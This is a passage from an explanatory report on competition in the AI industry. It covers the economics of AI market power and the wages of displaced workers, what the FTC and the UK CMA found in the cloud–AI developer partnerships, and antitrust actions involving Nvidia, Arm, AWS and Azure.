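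On this view, a regulator who looks only at applications may miss the source of a problem when it lies in the model or its training data. Narechania and Sitaraman say only that competition might help with bias and privacy, and that it would complement direct rules on both.

The caution is justified because the people a product harms are often not its customers. A police force buys facial recognition, but its errors harm the suspects it wrongly identifies. Ten competing suppliers would all still be trying to please the police. Whether competition protects privacy similarly depends on who pays firms, and for what. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study by Yifei Wang as evidence that competition can improve privacy, but *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, warns that competition can worsen it where firms earn money by profiling and manipulating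 people. More firms would then be competing to do this well.

### Expensive AI and displaced workers

Market power could also hurt people who never buy AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports its AI from a single foreign supplier. In one part of the economy, businesses can replace all their unskilled workers with AI. The displaced workers have to find jobs in the other part, which might include care work. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall.

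The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit that a business produces with AI, and an access fee that each business pays regardless of output. Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's real income, meaning what its income will buy, with AI (*W*₁) and without it (*W*₀):

*W*₁ / *W*₀ = (*m*₀ / *m*₁)^α × (*F* / (*F* + *φ*))^(α/(σ−1)) × (*Y*₁ / *Y*₀)

The first factor is the gain from cheaper production, where *m* is the cost of making one unit in the sector that uses AI and *α* is that sector's share of household spending. A high usage fee keeps *m*₁ high, which reduces the gain. The second factor is the loss of variety, where *F* is the fixed cost of running a business, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between products. An access fee as large as *F* would halve the number of businesses that a given national income can support. The third factor is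 the change in national income, *Y*. Both fees lower *Y* because the money goes abroad.

An AI supplier without competitors can deepen a displaced worker's losses by charging high prices. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, a third of which is unskilled wages, and AI causes those wages to fall by 30%. A business that went back to human workers while its rivals kept using AI would now have costs of $9. A supplier that charges only a usage fee can therefore raise it until production with AI also costs almost $9. If several suppliers competed, the cost might be $6. Assume that these products take half of household spending, that their prices move in line with costs, and that nothing else changes. The displaced worker's real wage then falls by about 26% with a single supplier, compared with about 10% if several compete.

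Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In the example, AI lowers the worker's pay, and market power then reduces what that pay can buy. Many economic models give the opposite result because employers use fewer machines when machines are expensive. Employers in the example adopt AI fully or not at all, so a somewhat higher fee brings back no jobs. The effect is less certain if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. Unskilled workers may then even gain from higher fees.

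Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different conclusion with a model in which businesses replace workers gradually. A monopolist's high price slows the replacement, so the wages of displaced workers fall less than they would under competition, although the economy produces less in total. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) similarly find that an AI company concerned above all with stable employment should charge even more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its product may replace low-paid workers. A company that cared about both profit and overall welfare would price closer to cost. (Restrepo advises Anthropic on economics.)

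Economists disagree about whether expensive AI would hurt displaced workers or shield them for a while. The answer depends largely on whether employers would keep more people if AI cost more. The three papers agree that high prices waste some of AI's benefits, but Athey and Scott Morton add that forcing prices down too far could weaken the incentive to develop AI. Their assumption of a single supplier does not fit today's market for AI models well, because several developers compete and prices have been falling. It fits the market for AI chips better. Their wage result is a warning about what a future monopoly could do, and nobody has yet observed it.

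### From economic power to political power

Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI companies to use their money to gain political influence, as other large companies have. They cite research showing that corporate lobbying shapes which issues American politicians take up and can stop regulation altogether, and that large companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on their own products. If most people get their information through a few AI models, the owners of those models may also gain influence by affecting what the public discusses. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that by the time governments understand a new technology well enough to regulate it, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

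A government that relies on these companies' spending for economic growth has a reason to go easy on them, even if they don't lobby. Ramzanali (2025) cites estimates that investment in AI data centres and computing supported 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Cloud companies and Nvidia also own stakes in the developers that buy from them, so trouble at one company could spread to the others.

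That does not show that the companies get what they want. AI Now, which describes the industry as an oligarchy, also reports that the US government proved in court that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. Large companies can evidently lose to a government willing to spend years on a case.

Marciniak describes a form of power that cloud and model companies can exercise without politicians. They decide what their customers may do, which research to permit and whose accounts to suspend. They set these terms in private contracts, but the terms work much like laws when people cannot do without the service. Marciniak calls this "private governance" and considers the risk to human rights greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. In Marciniak's view, concentration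 alone does not violate anyone's rights, and large firms also provide reliable services and make advanced tools widely available. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds governments and EU institutions, so a customer usually cannot invoke it directly against a cloud company.

Marciniak's most concrete examples concern data centres. Ireland's energy regulator adopted new rules for connecting them to the grid because their demand was growing so fast. In parts of London, they compete with new housing for scarce electricity capacity. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a data centre in Cerrillos to take account of climate change, amid disputes over water in the Santiago area. Concentration is only part of the cause of these conflicts, since ten medium-sized owners with the same total demand would use as much power and water. But Marciniak argues that a few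 very large buyers can influence how a region plans its electricity system while remaining free to build somewhere else.

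## What did competition authorities find in the AI partnerships?

The contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are mostly secret, so critics have had to judge them without seeing them. Two competition authorities were able to demand the documents. The FTC studied three partnerships between cloud companies and frontier developers, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated five deals to decide whether they counted as mergers. They found dependence in some of the deals, especially Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, but neither made any company change its contracts.

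### What the FTC found in the contracts

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, evidence of each investor's influence over its partner, and any internal studies of the effect on competition. The FTC staff published their findings a year later. They had to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term. Readers usually can't tell which companies agreed to it or how common it is.

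The sums of money come from press reports and company statements, and were current in January 2025.

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

Amazon and Google received non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. According to press reports, the investors also received a share of the developers' revenue, including from customers who bought directly from the developer.

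Some contracts gave the investor a say in the developer's business. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to notify its investor of important decisions in advance. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until July 2024. One developer effectively could neither release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud nor keep a much better version for its own customers. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider.

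### Where an invested dollar goes

The investors got much of their money back as sales, an arrangement that the FTC staff call circular spending. Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for shares, and Anthropic spends the dollar renting compute from Amazon. Anthropic has in effect sold the shares for computing time. Amazon's cloud business records $1 of revenue, but if the compute costs 70 cents to supply, Amazon has spent a net 70 cents on $1 of shares. It therefore loses 70 cents instead of a dollar if Anthropic fails and the shares become worthless.

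A pension fund that bought the same shares would risk the full dollar, so a cloud company can afford to outbid it. This advantage disappears when compute is scarce. If another customer would have paid Amazon $1 for the computing time Anthropic uses, Amazon loses that sale and the shares cost it a full dollar.

Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon within five years, the same amount Amazon first invested in it. Anthropic's reported spending commitment to Google was larger than Google's whole investment, so some of that money had to come from customers or other investors.

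The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw a link between the investments and the developers' cloud commitments, although one cloud company said publicly that its two deals were separate and negotiated by different teams. In the documents, one cloud company put a large cloud commitment first in its list of strategic reasons for its partnership. Another noted that it was taking little risk in building data centres for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

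Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and Anthropic received compute that it needed. The competition concern is that rival cloud companies can't compete for money a developer has already promised to spend with its investor. Circular spending also makes cloud revenue a less reliable sign of outside demand for AI, since part of that revenue began as the cloud company's own money.

### Three concerns and two dissents

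The FTC staff listed three possible effects to watch. The partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and skilled workers, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information.

A cloud company that owns part of a developer gains when the developer does well, so it has a reason to give competing developers less compute. During the chip shortage of 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. A cloud company also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs. These documents show that small developers struggled to get chips, but not that any cloud company withheld chips to protect its partner. Exclusive contracts could also hurt smaller cloud companies, which need large customers to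 grow.

Technical barriers, as well as contracts, make it difficult to switch clouds. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon's chips also need their own software, which makes it hard for developers to switch, much as Nvidia's CUDA does.

The most detailed evidence concerns cloud companies' access to their partners' sensitive information. At least one cloud company could see how many direct-sales customers its partner had. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs. In one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a participant called them the "primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. All three cloud companies develop their own models, and one described its partnership as a bridge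 until its own model could compete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in November 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

The developers also gained from the partnerships, getting engineering help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and in some cases discounts much larger than some advertised ones. The staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

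The staff did not assess whether any of the five companies had broken the law. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from other companies, such as rival cloud providers and smaller developers.

Two FTC commissioners thought even the list of concerns went too far. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the study but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the list as speculation. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry's future, and that readers should skip the list or treat it with great scepticism. Yet Ferguson also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these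 objections and suggested that a future study examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Ferguson is right that the study can't show any effect on competition. But the staff presented their concerns as possibilities and based them on actual contract terms. A company that supplies a developer, owns part of it and competes with it has mixed motives, whether or not competition later suffers.

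### How much influence makes a merger

The CMA had to decide whether each deal was a merger before it could ask whether the deal harmed competition. Under UK law, a merger can happen without one company buying another. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy significantly, for example through a power to veto some of its plans.
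- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice without a controlling shareholding.
- Legal control comes from holding a controlling interest.

Reaching any of these levels, or moving from a lower level to a higher one, can count as a merger. There is no sharp line between material influence and de facto control, so the CMA looks at the whole relationship.

In the 2024 cases, the target's UK turnover also had to exceed £70 million, or the two businesses had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA can refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation only within four months of the merger taking place or its main facts becoming public, whichever is later.

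The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that buying compute can be enough to give the supplier influence over a developer's commercial policy, if the developer becomes sufficiently dependent on that supplier. Exclusive contracts make such dependence more likely, as do terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology.

| Deal | Decision | Influence or control found | Why the case ended |
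|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection's staff | September 2024 | Control of part of Inflection's business | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No conclusion | Below the size thresholds |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
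| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | No new merger |

### Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that could convert into a stake of less than 1%. Microsoft had no seat on Mistral's board and supplied a fairly small part of its compute, and Mistral also offered its models through Amazon and others.

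Google had invested far more in Anthropic, but its shares carried no votes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google and sold its models through both, apparently to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed a lot of contact with Google, most of it about technical matters.

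Amazon's influence over Anthropic was a more interesting question than Google's, because Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and a larger investor, but the CMA never answered it. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) ended the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%. The PYMNTS headline *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI* wrongly presented this as a decision about the partnership's effect on competition.

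That reason for closing the case no longer applies, because Anthropic's revenue has grown. Even 1% of its $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026 would be $300 million. The CMA probably can't review the old deal because of the four-month limit, but it could review a new one that gave Amazon at least material influence over Anthropic.

### Inflection and OpenAI

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and got a licence to use its technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, but the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the team and its know-how as the core of the business, because AI technology soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it. Hiring such a team could count as a merger even without the licence. The CMA also counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's when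 it calculated the share of chatbot use in the UK, which took the total above 25%.

That allowed the CMA to consider the deal's effect on competition, and it found that Pi had offered little competition to protect. Pi had very few UK visits and had failed to increase or keep its users. Competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and they could have copied many of the features it was developing. This was the only one of the five cases that the CMA decided on competitive effects.

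The OpenAI case began after the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

It concluded that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before Altman's dismissal was announced, and hardly any direct contact with the board afterwards. Its job offers may have been essential to Altman's return, but so may the threat by most of OpenAI's staff to resign. When Altman and the board discussed new directors, Microsoft gave its views through Altman and did not have the deciding vote.

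Compute gave Microsoft more lasting leverage over OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it described five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage, with examples of how Microsoft had used them. OpenAI was renegotiating its compute supply around that time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. However, Microsoft's internal documents also discussed its control over OpenAI's compute.

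Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had raised money from new investors, made a deal with Apple and launched products that competed with Microsoft's. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up some of its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's compute. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The January changes mattered to this decision, so the case might have ended differently a year earlier.

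Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the largest of these partnerships, escaped merger review partly because it started so early. Microsoft agreed that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which would normally have been enough for a review. But the CMA did not investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by the time OpenAI had become important, it was too late to do so. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 did not permit a new review, because the CMA thought it had left Microsoft's level of influence unchanged.

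The EU also took no action on the partnership. Fortune (2024) reported that its regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal did not amount to a takeover.

### A closed case is not a clean bill of health

In four of the five cases, the CMA did not assess whether the deal harmed competition. Merger law gives it no power to judge a deal's effects, however serious, if the deal is not a merger or is too small or too old. The CMA said in its OpenAI decision that its conclusion did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had opened the case partly because it worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, and it did not have to decide whether that worry was justified.

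MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, a commentary from a regulatory news service, argues that the dependency test will catch only a few deals and may treat similar companies differently. The five cases partly support this criticism, since Microsoft's hiring of a small team counted as a merger while its $10 billion investment in a leading developer did not. But a much broader test could bring ordinary supply contracts under merger review, including contracts that help small developers get compute. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA concentrated on whether Google's agreements with Anthropic were exclusive. Companies therefore have a fairly clear way to stay outside merger law, which is to avoid exclusive agreements, and doing so also leaves developers freer.

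### What has changed since

The partnerships have become much less exclusive. Under the January 2025 terms, Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. OpenAI could also build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on its models. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had given up that right and held about 27% of OpenAI's restructured company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, though it now has several other suppliers.

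In November 2025, Anthropic added Microsoft to its existing cloud providers, Amazon and Google. The companies announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, at least twice what the two would invest. Circular spending has thus continued on a larger scale, with a chip supplier now among the investors.

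Having several suppliers eases the concern about switching more than it eases the other concerns. A developer that already runs its models on several clouds and types of chip can move some of its work if one supplier treats it badly, but it can't move everything quickly, because it has committed to spending billions of dollars with each supplier and few other suppliers have enough spare capacity.

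The move away from exclusive partnerships does less to address concerns about sensitive information. Each cloud company sees a smaller part of a developer's business, but more companies see some of it. Microsoft now also has a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with Microsoft's own models. Smaller developers may be worse off than under exclusive partnerships, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which once bought most of their compute from one or two companies, can now compete with start-ups for spare capacity at nearly all the large clouds.

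## How are authorities now acting on chips and clouds?

The partnership inquiries ended without changing any contract, but competition authorities have since turned to the suppliers of chips and cloud services. Nvidia faces questions about its acquisitions and sales practices, while Amazon and Microsoft may soon have new legal duties as cloud providers.

| Case | Legal tool | Latest reported status |
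|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Groq (US) | Merger notification rules | Formal request for information, September 2026 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face (US) | Merger review | Early questions, October 2026 |
| Nvidia and Run:ai (EU) | Merger referral from Italy | Approval in 2024; court ruling expected on 16 December 2026 |
| Nvidia's business conduct (France) | Abuse of dominance | Still open, October 2026 |
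| Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (EU) | Digital Markets Act | Preliminary finding in June 2026; no final decision by 6 December |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (UK) | Market investigation | Final report in July 2025, with further action left to newer powers |

### A licence instead of a takeover

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for inference, in a deal worth $20 billion. Nvidia also hired several Groq executives, including the company's founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq still exists as a company, and because the licence is non-exclusive, it can offer the same technology to others. The US Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

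Nvidia is suspected of weakening a competitor through a deal structured to avoid a merger review. US law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets and to wait before completing them. A non-exclusive licence followed by some job offers normally needs no report. However, under the notification rules, the agencies should disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid reporting and look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia's reasons for choosing a licence could therefore decide the case.

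Nvidia's spokesperson praised the Groq deal for rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc points out that this defends the deal's result without explaining its structure. Groq could continue to exist as a company but be unable to compete as it did before. The CMA used similar reasoning when it treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger. Stanciuc expects the American case to be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally focuses on changes of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control.

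Even if the department won, it could seek fines but probably would not force Nvidia to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to report a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, so a year's violation would cost at most about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of what the deal was worth. The inquiry may matter more as a warning to other companies planning to license a start-up's technology and hire its leaders.

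### Why a chipmaker would want Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the website where developers share open-weight models and data. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion and promised to keep the platform open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

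Nvidia and Hugging Face hardly compete with each other, so the main concern is foreclosure. Hugging Face also maintains free software that developers use to load and run models, including on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia could let support for those chips fall behind, or give more prominence to models that run best on its own. It might also learn from download records which models are becoming popular before its rivals do. Any of these would make it a little harder to leave CUDA, even if Nvidia never charged for Hugging Face's platform.

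This might not work. Most open-weight models have licences that let anyone copy the models to another website, so developers could leave if Nvidia treated them badly. The European Commission accepted a similar argument in 2018, when it let Microsoft buy GitHub, the leading website for sharing computer code. It concluded that closing GitHub to competing tools would drive away the developers who made it valuable. But developers might not notice if updates for AMD's chips arrived a few weeks late.

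It is also unclear how keen the Justice Department is to intervene. It declined to comment on the deal, but said it would continue to "prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That priority could lead it to protect Nvidia's competitors or to leave Nvidia alone. Stan reports that Nvidia is also discussing buying Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, or investing more in it. If both deals went ahead, Nvidia would own the main distributor of open-weight models and at least part of a company that makes them.

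### How a $12.9 billion deal can be too small

US authorities can review the Hugging Face purchase through the usual process because US notification rules depend mainly on a deal's value. The EU's rules depend on the companies' sales. Under the main test, the companies must have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two must each have more than €250 million in EU sales. An alternative test has lower limits but still requires at least two companies to each have more than €100 million in EU sales.

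Nvidia passes either test easily, but the target has to pass too. Sacra, a research firm, estimated Hugging Face's worldwide revenue at about $70 million in 2023. If that has since tripled and half of it comes from the EU, its EU revenue would be about €90 million, still below the lower limit. A buyer may pay billions for a start-up long before it has large sales, either for its future position or to keep a competitor from getting it. Thresholds based on sales will therefore miss many of the most important purchases in a young industry.

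Nvidia's agreement to buy Run:ai for about $700 million is the test case for reviewing deals that fall below the EU's merger thresholds. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software manages and optimises AI computing infrastructure, had too little revenue for the deal to meet them. Italy, however, has a "call-in" power that lets its competition authority demand notification of some smaller deals. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a deal must meet one of Italy's two sales thresholds or involve companies with combined worldwide sales of at least €5 billion, and it must also appear to pose a concrete risk to competition. According to a blog published by Wolters Kluwer, the power is broad enough to cover deals made in other countries.

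Italy used its call-in power, which can only get a deal reviewed, on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. It then referred the deal to the European Commission, as Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows national authorities to do. In the statement *European Commission*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes the purchase as a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance in GPUs by integrating Run:ai's software. The group and its allies had asked for an in-depth investigation, but the Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024 because it found no competition concerns in Europe (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

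Nvidia sued anyway, asking the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision to accept Italy's referral. Its application, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, relies on a September 2024 judgment about Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. In that judgment, the EU's highest court stopped the Commission from accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. Several countries then withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's Inflection deal. According to Weil, the Commission shifted its focus to referrals from countries with call-in powers.

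Italy had a power to review the Run:ai deal, so Nvidia has to argue that this kind of power isn't good enough. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* quotes Nvidia's complaint about "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". That is a serious objection, since companies want to know who may review a deal before they sign it. But if the threshold for review is precise, companies can also work out how to stay below it. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, reports that the judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts.

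The ruling, expected on 16 December 2026, should come before Nvidia completes the Hugging Face purchase. If the Commission wins, a country with a call-in power could refer that deal too, if the deal met the conditions for using the power. If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still use their own powers, but the Commission might be unable to take over their cases, so Nvidia could face several national reviews instead of one in Brussels. A speaker at a Brussels conference, reported by MLex, counted nine EU countries with call-in powers and another 12 due to get them, and called the result "a huge headache" for companies.

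### How Nvidia treats its customers

Merger review can't deal with power that a company already has, so authorities have to show that the company abused it. French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on Nvidia. In mid-2024 the French authority warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA in a study of generative AI. Its general rapporteur said in July 2026 that the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

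Dependence on CUDA is not illegal in itself. Developers chose it partly because it worked well, and Nvidia has no general duty to make its software run on AMD's chips. The authority would need evidence that Nvidia exploited the dependence, for example by punishing customers who bought from a competitor. If the authority found an abuse, it could fine Nvidia up to 10% of its worldwide sales and order the company to change its behaviour. The order could matter more than the fine, because it might reduce the risk to a cloud company of also buying AMD's chips.

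The Justice Department has its own long-running investigation of Nvidia's conduct, begun under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and whether it pressured buyers. These subjects are related because a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for scarce chips may be reluctant to order from AMD, especially if Nvidia owns some of its shares. During a shortage, though, it is difficult to tell whether Nvidia delayed a customer's chips as punishment or the delay was ordinary.

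Arm is reportedly facing a US inquiry as well. The British company licenses processor designs that Nvidia, Amazon and Google use in their data centres. It has also started developing its own chips, which gives it a reason to treat competing chip designers worse. Qualcomm, one of its largest customers, complained to several authorities in 2025 that Arm was restricting access to its technology. Regulators had a similar fear when Nvidia tried and failed to buy Arm, but this time the competitor would be Arm itself.

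### Clouds as gatekeepers

The EU is trying to avoid this kind of case-by-case proof for cloud companies. In June 2026 it told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services, such as Amazon's marketplace and Windows, but that status doesn't extend to their clouds.

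The EU's Digital Markets Act normally presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These thresholds suit social networks and app stores, but a cloud company's customers are mostly businesses, and the millions of people who visit a website hosted on AWS may not know they depend on it. AWS and Azure therefore miss the thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service after investigating its importance and market position.

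The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) bases that position on the two clouds' size, their long-standing lead, and the cost of leaving them. It adds that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new AI demand within their own ecosystems. A business that wants a particular model may choose the cloud that offers it, then move its data there too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with several clouds have weakened this effect, because customers can now get their models from more providers.

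If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products over competing ones, and they would have to let customers move their data elsewhere and make their clouds work with rival services. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). The Act also forbids gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This rule is directly relevant to the fear that a cloud company will copy a successful customer, and to the flow of sensitive information that the FTC found in the partnerships.

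But the Act would not give a developer any right to scarce chips. Its requirement to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A start-up could move its data out of AWS more easily and still find no other cloud with enough GPUs. The Commission seems aware that rules for online platforms may not suit the cloud, since it opened a separate investigation in November 2025 into whether the Act's current duties are effective for cloud services.

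Both companies object. AWS argues that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment. The first point is partly right, because from 12 January 2027 the Data Act will ban the fees that cloud companies charge customers for switching, but it has no general ban on companies favouring their own products. Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google's cloud and Gemini, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Bloomberg's coverage. Google's cloud is now not much smaller than Microsoft's, so rules for only its two larger competitors could help Google win customers from them.

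Bloomberg reported in October that the Commission planned to make its final decision in November, though Bloomberg's sources warned that the date could slip. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the designations were coming, but the Commission had still not made them on 6 December, according to Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*. Even if the Commission acted before the end of the year, the duties would not apply in full until mid-2027.

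### The British investigation

The UK's CMA reached similar conclusions in a market investigation that ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of between 1,800 and 3,200, well above the worldwide figure. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, which the CMA blamed on technical barriers and the fees for moving data out of a cloud. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

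The CMA's investigators could have ordered remedies themselves, but instead recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" under a 2024 law. Like the EU's gatekeeper status, this would let the CMA impose lasting duties, but it could tailor them to each company and revise them as the market changed. That flexibility is useful for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, though this route also meant starting a second investigation after the first had taken nearly two years. In March 2026 the CMA said it would begin with Microsoft's business software, while Amazon and Microsoft took steps on fees and on making their clouds work together.

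### How far competition law can reach

Akimitsu's argument that merger review can't reach the most concentrated layers is most convincing for gallium. The Chinese government controls gallium exports, so a foreign competition authority has no realistic way to open up the supply.

Foreign ownership matters less for private companies. Competition authorities can act against a foreign company if its conduct harms customers in their own country. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to pay $300 million and $185 million. Both now supply memory for AI chips. The reported inquiry into Arm also concerns a foreign company. ASML is Dutch, so it is foreign to the American agencies but fully subject to EU competition law.

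ASML is protected from antitrust action mainly because it gained its position by developing machines that its rivals could not match, so regulators have no merger to block. They could punish ASML for abusing its position, but they can't make another company capable of building the machines. Much the same is true of TSMC.

The Nvidia cases count against Akimitsu's broader conclusion that the debate has focused on the wrong layers. Authorities could stop Nvidia from acquiring the main distributor of open-weight models or from penalising customers who also buy from AMD. But none of the current investigations has restricted Nvidia so far, and the Commission approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions. A successful case would also not change the layers above Nvidia. AMD and Google could compete for Nvidia's customers on fairer terms, but they would still depend on TSMC to make most of their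 chips and on the same three suppliers for memory.

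## Why does compute governance rely on a concentrated supply chain?

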